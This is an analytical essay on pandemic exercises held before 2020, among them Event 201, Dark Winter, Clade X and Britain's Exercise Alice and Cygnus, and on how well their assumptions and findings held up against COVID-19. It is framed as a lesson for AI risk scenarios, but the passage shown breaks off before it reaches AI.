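# Pandemic exercises before 2020, the course of COVID-19, and what the comparison says about AI scenarios

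## What a scenario exercise is and how it can be checked against events

A pandemic exercise is a rehearsal for an outbreak. The organisers write a story about a spreading disease, give officials, doctors or executives roles like the ones they would hold in a real crisis, and ask them for decisions as the story gets worse. Governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) and research centres ran many of these exercises before COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now use much the same method, writing or acting out stories in which advanced AI does harm on a very large scale. Nobody can yet check those stories against the catastrophe they describe, but the pandemic exercises can be checked against COVID-19, which gives us a rare chance to see how well this way of thinking about disasters works.

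Event 201, the best-known case, shows why scenario exercises are hard to check against events. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, held the exercise in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus killed 65 million people. About ten weeks later, China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. In *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), dated 24 January, the Center said it had not predicted the outbreak. It explained that it had modelled a fictional virus, with inputs unlike those of the real one, and was not now forecasting 65 million deaths. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, called the model "relatively crude" in Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) and said its only purpose was to start a discussion.

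That disclaimer is fair, but it means the hosts can't be blamed for the death toll or credited for choosing a coronavirus. Much can still be checked, but this first requires separating what the designers wrote into the story from what the players found out.

### Kinds of exercise and their purposes

The most common kind of scenario exercise is the tabletop, a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolds. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the American doctrine on exercises. Its *Exercise Descriptions* describes simple tabletops, in which the story stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems, and more advanced ones, in which scripted messages, phone calls or videos keep changing the situation. In a functional exercise, organisations operate their real command centres and procedures in real time but usually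 only pretend to move people and supplies, while in a full-scale exercise they actually move them. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* describes one that Vietnam's health ministry ran over three days in August 2018, which used trained actors and began with a single case of severe pneumonia.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, cost less than exercises that move ambulances, so they are more common. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, found that the WHO supported 117 exercises between 2016 and 2019 and received reports on 56. Of those, 36 included a tabletop, ten a functional exercise and ten a full-scale one.

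In a tabletop exercise, a player can announce that the laboratories will send out test kits, and the discussion moves on whether or not the kits would have worked. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, told Stern in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* that many American failings during COVID-19 came from not having practised capacities the country supposedly had. Stern uses "functional" for any exercise in which people actually do things, including FEMA's full-scale type. Tabletops are likely to reveal disputes over authority and money but to be poor at finding equipment that breaks.

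Organisers run scenario exercises to train people, to find gaps in a plan, or to alarm powerful people. *PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a WHO training exercise built like a board game, in which vaccine managers spend a day collecting resource cards and getting doses to the people of an invented country. Organisers looking for gaps in a plan write an after-action report that lists what worked and what needs fixing. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes an exercise meant to educate senior leaders and the public, which it distinguishes from testing one organisation's protocols. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum worried that world leaders were not taking pandemics seriously enough and wanted to make them face the possible toll, according to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*.

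*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that exercises raise participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in plans, but describes their effect on performance in real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed story of how events might go, with no probability attached unless someone states one. A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or a range, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. The two come from rival schools. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge anything beyond plausibility, while forecasters think they can work out the odds.

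Designers often choose a scenario because it would be terrible, even though they know it is unlikely. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, said in 1999 that the likelihood of a smallpox attack was small. Two years later the centre built an exercise around one. British planners similarly use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of a risk, as a planning target. The government published one paper on such a scenario from the COVID-19 period, *Timing and Triggering of NPIs* by the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, with an added note that the results should not be taken as a forecast of what was most likely.

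Forecasters can be checked for calibration, which is the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events, about ten should happen; if twenty-five do, the probabilities were far too low. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Pandemic exercises normally give no probabilities, and there has been only one COVID-19 pandemic to compare them with, so their calibration can't be measured and they have to be checked in another way.

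### Sorting what an exercise contains

The most useful step is to sort each exercise's content by where it came from. Three of the examples below come from Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001.

| Content | Where it comes from | Example | What events can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Designers write them in beforehand | How fast smallpox spreads | The designers' picture of the threat |
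| Problems in play | Players run into them while deciding | A dispute over who commands the National Guard | Foresight about institutions |
| Recommendations | Hosts and players draw them up afterwards | Vaccinate emergency workers before any attack | Whether anyone acted, and whether acting helped |
| Absences | They show up only when a real crisis comes | Faulty test kits in February 2020 | Foresight about institutions |

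A scenario's assumptions are not evidence of how governments behave, because the designers could have chosen others. In *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, Lakoff describes how the designers of Dark Winter chose a transmission rate. They looked at 34 European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and used the rate from the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. That rate was not the most likely one, but it would produce a cascading crisis. Together with the size of the attack and the small stock of vaccine, it ensured that no decision open to the players could avert disaster. If the medical system collapses in such a scenario, the collapse follows from the inputs, so counting it later as a correct prediction about hospitals would be a mistake.

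Problems that arise during play are better evidence than scripted ones, since the players bring experience the designers may lack. The hosts of Dark Winter recruited former senior officials partly because they knew at first hand how people in those jobs would react. But designers also shape what happens in play. Dark Winter's designers had decided in advance to draw attention to the missing plans for federal and state coordination, and controllers playing deputies gave the participants facts and options. So when a governor and a member of the National Security Council clashed over the National Guard, their dispute was partly a result of the design. Steering play in this way is ordinary practice. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) tells planners of functional and full-scale exercises to write down the "expected player actions" for each scripted event, and controllers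 use the script to keep play within bounds.

A finding therefore deserves more weight if it surprised the people running the exercise. John Hamre, whose think tank co-hosted Dark Winter, told Congress that they had expected to spend their time on the mechanisms of government and ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?" That concern looks more like a discovery than the vaccine shortage does.

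The problems an exercise missed also test foresight. If something went badly wrong in 2020 and neither the designers nor the experienced officials taking part had raised it, the experts had a blind spot. Kelly Wroblewski, who works for the association of American public health laboratories and took part in a federal exercise in 2019, told Scientific American that laboratory testing was "often overlooked in these simulations". A single omission proves little, because nobody can cover everything in an afternoon, but the same omission across many exercises is harder to excuse. The organisers' choice of topic also affects which problems are found. Copper and colleagues found that the strengths, problems and recommendations in the WHO reports all matched the capacities the exercise had set out to test.

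An exercise's recommendations are a poor guide to its foresight. They record what the hosts wanted done, and sometimes what they had wanted before they started. Good advice, if followed, can also prevent the problem an exercise predicted and so make the exercise look wrong. Not long after Dark Winter, the US government committed itself to a national supply of smallpox vaccine. If an attack had come later, there might have been doses for everyone, and the exercise would have looked wrong about the shortage.

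### Three measures of an epidemic

One assumption that can be checked is the basic reproduction number, or R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Small differences in R0 compound quickly. *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) set it at 1.7, so one case leads to about 200 new cases in the tenth round of infection (1.7 to the power of ten). In February 2020 the secretariat of the British government's scientific advisory group put the figure for Wuhan at 2 to 3 in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020). At 2.5, the tenth round brings about 9,500 new cases. Both calculations assume that nobody changes their behaviour. Rivers noted that people do change it in real outbreaks, and that this tends to slow the spread.

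The case fatality rate is the share of identified cases that die. It is higher than the share of all infected people who die, because mild infections tend to go uncounted. In the Event 201 model, half of infected people became severely ill, and on average 14% of those died. Everyone in the mild half recovered, so 7% of all infected people died. The exercise counted only severe infections as cases, which made its case fatality rate 14%. Nautilus gave a third figure, 10%, and compared it with an early estimate of 5.7% for COVID-19. Such comparisons mean little unless the reader knows which infections each figure counts.

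Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. If a country usually loses 1,000 people a week and loses 1,400 in one week, it has 400 excess deaths, even if doctors named the disease on only 250 death certificates. The measure counts people who died of the disease without being tested and people who died of something else because the hospitals were full, so it is a better measure of the whole disaster than of the virus alone.

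### How a comparison goes wrong

When many exercises have been held, at least one is likely to resemble the next outbreak by chance, so a single resemblance shows little. Journalists speak of dozens of pandemic simulations in the two decades before COVID-19, and the full number must be far larger. 46 of the WHO reports from 2016 to 2019 dealt with epidemics or pandemics, and *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* reports that Thailand alone had held at least one tabletop exercise in every province by about 2010. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each of forty exercises had an independent 5% chance of closely resembling the next real outbreak. The chance that at least one would do so is then 87% (1 − 0.95^40).

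In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, ran a tabletop exercise about a monkeypox pandemic. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* reports that the fictional outbreak began on 15 May 2022. That same month, real monkeypox appeared in several countries where it was not normally found. NTI called this "purely a coincidence". The scenario matched the real outbreak only in the disease's name and the date, since the fictional strain was engineered and killed some 270 million people.

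The SARS and MERS outbreaks had made a coronavirus an obvious choice for a pandemic exercise, and Vietnam had used MERS in its own exercise fourteen months before Event 201. Event 201's hosts therefore needed no secret knowledge to choose one, though some people have taken the exercise as proof that they knew what was coming. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) points out that similar exercises by the same hosts were not followed by outbreaks like those in their scenarios. Most countries' exercises were about influenza, according to *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risk, so the choice of virus looks much less prescient when all the exercises are considered together.

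Vague findings can also make an exercise look more accurate than it was. Among the most common problems in the WHO reports were the lack of a unified command and poor engagement with the community, which could equally describe the response to an earthquake. A finding should count as a hit only if it names an institution and a failure that might not have happened. A 2019 American exercise found that the federal health department lacked clear authority to lead a pandemic response, which meets that standard, whereas "coordination will be difficult" does not.

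Hindsight can also distort the comparison. By 4 March 2020, Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) had already called the pandemic "utterly predictable" and cited Event 201. Scientists had warned for years that a pandemic would come, but a warning without a date cannot be proved wrong. The assessment also depends on when it is made. Journalists who reviewed the exercises in mid-2020, when leaky travel bans and crowded hospitals were in the news, could find a good deal of foresight in them. Stern, writing almost three years into the pandemic, found that the same exercises had done much worse on later developments, such as new variants and the speed of vaccine development. An assessment from the summer of 2020 therefore covers only the opening months, and the later years need to be assessed separately.

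## Exercises and planning scenarios from Dark Winter to Clade X, 2001 to 2018

The best-known American pandemic exercises began as rehearsals for a biological attack. According to Scientific American, biosecurity specialists borrowed the form from military war games to find out where health systems would fail and to scare policymakers into fixing them. In Dark Winter (2001), Atlantic Storm (2005) and Clade X (2018), attackers use a virus, and the players act as national leaders or their advisers. The two scenarios from these years that most resemble COVID-19 were documents with no attackers or players, one written for civil protection planners in Germany and the other for public health communicators in the United States.

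### Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm and the smallpox stockpile

In Dark Winter, twelve current and former senior officials played the US National Security Council for two days. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) gives the designers' assumptions. Terrorists release smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta and infect 3,000 people, each of whom infects ten more. Only about 20% of Americans have some immunity from childhood vaccination, and the players have 12 million doses of vaccine.

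The players decided to vaccinate patients' contacts and health and safety workers in the affected states, and to set some vaccine aside for the military. Six days after they first heard of the outbreak, 1.25 million doses remained. By day 13 there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, the vaccine had run out, and no more would arrive for at least four weeks. The experts briefing the players still expected to contain the epidemic, but said that in the worst case, with no new vaccine and no broad containment measures, it could reach 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

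Those 3 million cases match three rounds of tenfold spread, from 3,000 people to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. If each case infected three people instead of ten, three rounds would end at 81,000. The assumed rate of spread accounts for nearly all of the projected toll, and it was probably too high. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* in December 2001, estimated that one smallpox case in a modern population would infect between 3.5 and 6 others. With their figures, the third round comes to between about 129,000 and 648,000 cases, which would still be a national disaster.

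The designers had based their rate on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and, by Lakoff's account, settled on the figure from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett objected that the exercise ignored who had caught smallpox there. The victims were mainly marginalised Kosovan Albanians, and the outbreak was hard to control partly because they had so little public health infrastructure. Barrett's main complaint was that Dark Winter drew attention to violence and away from the social conditions in which diseases spread. His point also casts doubt on the rate, since an epidemic among people with little access to public health services may be a poor guide to one in Philadelphia.

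The designers said they had not meant their assumptions as definitive predictions, but such assumptions can still influence policy. The US government later planned to offer smallpox vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Scientific American reported that the plan was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that some scientists saw little data to support vaccination on that scale. The models' figures for how smallpox spreads came from Africa before 1977, where the disease might have behaved quite differently than it would in a modern, unvaccinated city.

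The smallpox vaccine stockpile was Dark Winter's most concrete legacy. The United States had 15.4 million doses at the time of the exercise, and by March 2002 Acambis was under contract to make 209 million more. Tom Inglesby, who co-wrote the published analysis of Dark Winter and later directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Scientific American that the exercises and the memory of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks had encouraged Congress to act. The anthrax letters arrived about four months after Dark Winter, so it's impossible to tell how much of the stockpile was due to the exercise.

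The players' reactions hold up better than the numbers because they don't depend on whether each case infects three people or ten. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, admitted that he knew nothing about a threat that could cause havoc in his state, and warned that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". The players kept asking for information that nobody could give them, such as where the attacks had happened and how large the epidemic was likely to get. Some favoured quarantining whole areas before they understood what that would involve.

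After 2001, tabletop exercises spread from Washington to the rest of the country. In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) drew lessons from 31 exercises they ran with state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006.

Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, simulated smallpox attacks in several countries. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* describes outbreaks in Istanbul, Frankfurt and Rotterdam, then attacks later the same day in the United States, at sites including Los Angeles International Airport and Penn Station in New York. The designers chose a lower rate of spread this time, with each case causing about three more. Governments had also stockpiled vaccine by then, so the players argued about sharing it, and countries that had it were reluctant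 to give it up. The experts behind the exercise concluded that smallpox was no longer the worst case, because a vaccine existed, and that a new virus, natural or engineered, could be more dangerous.

### Two coronavirus scenarios on paper

Most official planning in these years, in Britain and elsewhere, concerned influenza, but the German government also analysed a coronavirus scenario. Its 2012 report on risk analysis in civil protection, which the Bundestag published in January 2013, covers a flood and a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario, in which an invented virus called Modi-SARS passes from wild animals to people in Asia. Infected travellers reach Germany before the WHO's first official warning arrives.

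Without countermeasures, each case infects three others. The authorities carry out their pandemic plans quickly and well, closing schools and banning large events, but can't stop the spread. About 300 days in, 6 million Germans are ill at once. Hospitals run short of protective equipment and disinfectant because they rely on fast resupply and manufacturers can't keep up. The virus then mutates so that recovered people can catch it again, and two more waves follow. The three waves cause 29 million, 23 million and 26 million illnesses over about three years, until a vaccine becomes available.

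In the scenario, at least 7.5 million people die in Germany, out of a population of about 80 million. The planners assumed that the disease would kill about 10% of the people who fell ill, including about 1% of sick children and half of patients over 65. This made it far deadlier than COVID-19. In other respects the scenario closely resembled the pandemic that began seven years later, with a coronavirus, repeated waves, reinfection by a changed virus and a shortage of protective equipment.

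The German planners also estimated how often such an event might happen, which the American designers avoided. They placed Modi-SARS in a class of events expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. This makes the scenario a forecast of sorts, but one outbreak can't test so wide a range, and COVID-19 was too mild to count as the event they described.

*The SPARS Pandemic*, which the Johns Hopkins centre published in October 2017, is a story set in 2025 to 2028. It was written for people who explain health emergencies to the public, and has discussion questions after each episode. A new coronavirus appears in St Paul, Minnesota. Early estimates greatly overstate how deadly it is, and when the American case fatality rate turns out to be 0.6%, many people conclude that they were right not to worry. A vaccine called Corovax is ready within a year of the first cases, but it is difficult to get people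 to take it.

SPARS gives the reluctant groups different reasons. Some African Americans distrust the vaccine because of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Believers in natural medicine doubt that they need it, and anti-vaccination activists use social media to bring the various objectors together. Later, reports of lasting side effects appear, and officials who had promised that the vaccine was safe have to decide what to say. SPARS raised the possibility that a government might have plenty of vaccine but too few people willing to take it, whereas in Dark Winter the public was desperate for vaccine and the government had run out.

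Both documents show that some experts could imagine a pandemic much like COVID-19. But neither involved players, so Clade X is the main source of evidence from these years on how officials behave under pressure.

### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins centre ran Clade X in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018, before an audience of about 150, and streamed it live on Facebook. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* lists the players and the funder, the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project. Ten people played members of a US National Security Council. Julie Gerberding played the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a job she had held, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, played the health secretary. Representative Susan Brooks played herself. Inglesby, the centre's director, chaired the meetings as national security adviser.

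Eric Toner spent a year designing the scenario. In it, a terrorist group called A Brighter Dawn wants to shrink the world's population. The group inserts genes from Nipah, a rare virus that attacks the brain, into a parainfluenza virus, from a family that normally causes colds. Toner modelled the group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but he said in Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* that a similar virus could just as easily emerge in nature.

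Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018) contain almost all of the briefings. In the scenario, each infected person infects two or three others. About half of patients become only mildly ill but can still pass the disease on. The other half become severely ill, and about 20% of those die even with good care, so roughly 10% of everyone infected dies. The players met four times as the scenario progressed.

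| Meeting | Time since first illness | Cases worldwide | Deaths worldwide | One question for the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 4 weeks | Over 400 | About 50 | Suspend flights from Germany and Venezuela? |
| 1 June | 6 weeks | Over 5,000 | Over 630 | Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? |
| 17 June | 8 weeks | 34,172 | 7,399 | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? |
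| 15 September | 5 months | 8.7 million | 3.1 million | Who gets the vaccine first? |

By September, deaths equaled 36% of known cases, more than three times the 10% fatality rate that the designers had assumed for all infections. Half of infections were mild, and most of those had not been counted. Hospitals in many countries were failing.

The mild cases are Clade X's most important epidemiological idea, because people who hardly feel ill keep travelling and meeting others. At their first meeting, the players heard that fever screening at airports might miss people who were mildly ill or still incubating the virus. They also heard that Australia, China and Singapore had already stopped travel from both countries and that 65% of Americans wanted the United States to do the same. Gerberding argued against a ban, saying that stopping one leg of a journey would achieve little because Frankfurt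 was a hub. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) quotes her calling travel bans "not effective, impractical and potentially harmful".

The president suspended travel for four weeks anyway, and by 1 June the United States had 12 cases. No one played the president. Sun (2018), in *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*, reported that the character repeatedly overrode the advisers' agreed advice for short-term political reasons. This was partly a practical way to keep the story on course whatever the players recommended. It also means that the designers scripted the travel ban's failure. Gerberding's objection is better evidence than that scripted failure, because she made it before she knew what would happen.

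The same caution applies to the hosts' conclusion. In the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018), a member of the Center's staff attributed the disaster to a lack of long-term investment rather than to bad choices by the players. The players' choices could not have been to blame, because the scenario gave them none that would have averted the disaster. The claim about investment may well be right, but the exercise could not show it.

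Some details of the later briefings resemble the events of 2020. Medical supplies run short, schools close, the CDC encourages people to work from home, and states consider cancelling in-person voting. Other details are more like a thriller, with terrorists seizing a city in Jordan and the United States sending a brigade of about 4,500 to help, many of whom die of the virus. Diagnostic testing gets very little attention. The CDC has already developed a test by the first meeting, and the slides describe no problems with it.

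### The Clade X death toll

In the Clade X scenario, 150 million people died, but published accounts disagree about how long that took. *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), the announcement from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which hosted the exercise, says they died "within a year", 15 million of them in the United States. According to Sun, the toll was reached after 20 months without a vaccine. Business Insider, which interviewed Toner, also gave 20 months and put the American toll at 15 to 20 million.

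The slides stop at month five, with 3.1 million dead, and the players learned the rest from a video epilogue. Even so, the slides fit an ending at month 20 better than one at month 12. At the 17 June meeting, modellers told the players that between 0.5 and 2 million Americans might die over the following year. Month 12 falls within that year, and 15 million American deaths by then would be more than seven times the modellers' upper figure. In September the players heard that there could be enough vaccine for 80% of Americans in six to nine months, which means month 11 at the earliest. That first vaccine then failed, and an ending at month 12 would leave hardly any time for this to happen.

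Month 20 is therefore the better reading for both tolls, though it doesn't explain the hosts' announcement. On either reading, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, suffered at least 10% of the deaths in the scenario.

Many headlines gave a much larger figure. Fox News reported that the mock virus had killed 900 million people, and the *Toronto Sun* warned of a billion. Toner used the 900 million figure for what could happen after the exercise ended if vaccine efforts kept failing. It is extreme even by the scenario's own assumptions. If everyone alive in 2018 had caught the virus and 10% had died, the toll would have been about 760 million. Reaching 900 million would require nearly everyone to be infected and the death rate to rise as hospitals collapsed. The World Economic Forum article added to the confusion by giving the outcome as "hundreds of millions of deaths".

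The hosts did not present any of these figures as likely. The same article describes Clade X as a possible pandemic with a sound scientific basis, though not necessarily the most probable one. Inglesby told Sun they had wanted a plausible story without "a Disney ending".

### What the players raised and what the hosts recommended

The players agreed unanimously that one senior official, placed above the agencies and with access to the president, should coordinate the response. A week before the exercise, the White House official responsible for leading the American response to a pandemic had left, and a reorganisation had broken up his team. The players' recommendation can be checked against later events because it concerns a specific, newly vacant job.

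Hamburg also said that experts could no longer assume the public would listen to them, and that a single false story could derail a sound policy. Participants and observers thought afterwards that the exercise should have given more time to misinformation on social media. The SPARS scenario, from the same research centre, had covered that subject in detail seven months earlier.

The Clade X slides listed three groups to favour when allocating vaccine: essential workers, the people most likely to benefit, or the winners of a lottery. The players' argument went beyond these options. Jim Talent, a former senator playing the defense secretary, asked whether the United States would share vaccine with countries that could not make their own. Jeffrey Smith, playing the CIA director, replied that other countries would judge America by how it behaved. The same question had already divided the players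 in Atlantic Storm.

The hosts closed with six recommendations for the United States:

1. Develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months instead of years.
2. Build a strong and lasting global health security system.
3. Build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic.
4. Plan how to use all of the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe.
5. Pursue an international strategy for research that increases the risk of pandemics.
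6. Prepare the national security community for infectious disease emergencies.

The first recommendation follows from a script in which the vaccine fails. The fourth has more to do with how American healthcare works. In June, hospitals around Washington were full and others refused to take their patients. The players learned that the federal government has little authority over private hospitals, which make up the great majority of American hospitals.

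Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argued in Scientific American that biosecurity experts often focused on vaccines at the expense of what he called the "middle game". This is the period after a disease has escaped containment and before a vaccine exists, when a country needs testing, treatment, contact tracing and quarantine. The third recommendation covers that work in principle, but the magazine found that discussion after Clade X had centred on vaccines, which are easier to ask for than the repair of a whole public health system.

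In January 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran Clade X again with the Johns Hopkins centre. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) records that the players included three serving members of Congress and two senior officials of the Trump administration.

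## British exercises and worst-case planning, 2003 to 2019

The British government ran most of its pandemic exercises itself to test its own plans, whereas the hosts of Clade X were outside government and could only make recommendations to it. A public inquiry later obtained the British records, so readers can trace a finding from the exercise that produced it to the arrival of COVID-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives the first conclusions of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to compel evidence. After considering evidence from 68 witnesses and more than 18,000 documents, Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

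### One worst case for each risk

British planning started with a classified national risk assessment, which Cabinet Office officials compiled with other departments. They grouped similar risks and wrote one reasonable worst-case scenario for each group, with estimates of its likelihood and its toll. Each scenario had to be plausible, represent the group's consequences well, and meet a threshold of likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

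Infectious disease had two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new disease. Hallett gives the figures.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
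| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures match two assumptions in the government's 2011 pandemic strategy, that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die. In 2019 half the population was 32.8 million people, and 2.5% of that is 820,000.

The other new disease kills 10% of its cases, four times the influenza's rate, but in the 2019 figures the influenza makes 16,400 times as many people ill. Planners based the new disease on SARS, the coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003 and caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. Hallett calls relying on SARS alone a significant error. The expert committee that advised on the scenario in 2013 called such an outbreak likely but declined to estimate its impact.

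Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effects were hard to predict for an unknown virus. In the 2019 scenario for other diseases, however, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario therefore covered a new coronavirus that contact tracing failed to stop.

In a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. This base rate implies a chance of about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97^5). The same briefing gave the worst case as 750,000 deaths. The 3% covered influenza pandemics of any severity, so it was not the yearly chance of 750,000 deaths, though a busy minister could easily read it that way. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu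 pandemic, had already recorded unease that people might mistake worst-case scenarios for predictions.

The 2011 strategy stated that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new influenza virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in Britain. It included plans to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and to encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives. The strategy had not been updated and was still in force when COVID-19 arrived.

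### Exercise Alice

Britain's first exercises of this period were about a coronavirus. In June 2003, after the country's only confirmed SARS case, health officials held Exercise Shipshape for south-west England and Wales. It pointed to weaknesses in contact tracing, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity, and to the need for a care home strategy. Northern Ireland's Exercise Goliath followed in December, and its evaluators thought the players had spent too little time on how to stop the virus from spreading. Planners then turned to influenza, and more than 5,000 people took part in Exercise Winter Willow in 2007. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 turned out to be mild, which Hallett thinks gave the British governments a false sense of security.

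Exercise Alice, held in 2016, again dealt with a coronavirus. Sally Davies, then England's Chief Medical Officer, commissioned it after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in South Korea. MERS, a coronavirus disease, had by then killed more than a third of the people known to have caught it. Davies (2016) wrote in a letter inviting participants that she wanted to explore how the health system would respond if a number of infected patients needed treatment in England.

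Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day tabletop exercise in London on 15 February with 32 participants. In the scenario, 60 people travel to Saudi Arabia and come home apparently well. Ten days later, three of them go to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The scenario ends with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts, few enough for health workers to follow up one by one.

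The players argued most about whether to restrict people's movements. They used "quarantine" and "self-isolation" interchangeably until it became clear that quarantine was enforced and self-isolation was voluntary. Some thought enforcement impractical and legally risky. Others suggested putting people in hotels, as South Korea had done, or holding them at designated medical sites. The most practical proposal was for people to stay at home, with a leaflet and daily contact with health staff. The players asked what had happened to the roughly 17,000 people South Korea had quarantined, and how to treat someone who had been exposed but needed regular dialysis. They did not settle the matter and asked for an options plan weighing costs and benefits.

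This is one of the better pieces of foresight in any exercise before 2020, because the problem came from the players rather than the script. Nobody had scripted an answer, and the players correctly saw that the country did not have one. The knowledge also reached someone who would later need it, since the list of participants includes Chris Whitty, who became England's Chief Medical Officer in October 2019.

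Alice produced 12 actions. Besides the quarantine plan, they included a briefing paper on South Korea's outbreak, a plan for taking samples from people in the community, a live system for collecting data on contacts and a video on protective equipment. Hallett describes another action as a diagnostic test procedure with a plan to scale up capacity. The original wording, "serology assay procedure", is narrower. It means a blood test for antibodies, which mainly shows whether someone has already been infected. The players had linked this to scaling up diagnostic tools in general, so Hallett's reading is reasonable. But nobody at Alice recommended anything close to the mass testing of 2020.

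The table of actions has a column for the organisation responsible, but the column is blank. Hallett found that the Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, should have assigned the actions and never did. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, conceded to the Inquiry that not all the actions had been completed. The South Korea paper and the quarantine plan were among those unfinished.

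Officials had defended their record before the Inquiry began its hearings. *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), a letter from the UK Health Security Agency, goes through the 12 actions one by one. The agency, which had taken over Public Health England's work on infectious disease, replied that staff had developed the antibody test, used it when a traveller brought MERS into England in August 2018, and also published definitions of a close contact and guidance on sampling. It described four actions as outside Public Health England's remit, which tends to support Hallett's point that nobody had taken charge of them. On South Korea, the agency answered that screening at ports had proved of minimal use, and it did not mention a briefing paper. On quarantine, it said background research had informed its guidance but enforcement was for others to decide.

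Alice therefore seems to have helped England handle a single imported case, but the hardest question from the exercise was left unanswered. The unwritten briefing paper may have mattered more than it seems. After its own MERS outbreak, South Korea added spare isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In an internal review in September 2020, the British health department accepted that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood the response in Asian countries.

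Few people outside the health service knew about the missing work, so few could have pressed for it. City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago* reported that Public Health England had withheld details of Alice, citing national security, until a hospital consultant obtained them with a freedom of information request.

### Exercise Cygnus

Eight months after Alice, the government held Cygnus, a much larger exercise about influenza. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), it ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 representatives of government departments, the health service, local emergency planners and six prisons. In this functional exercise, participants mostly stayed at their usual posts and communicated by phone and email. It centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre,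 and ministers chaired two of them. Planning had begun in 2014, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa delayed it.

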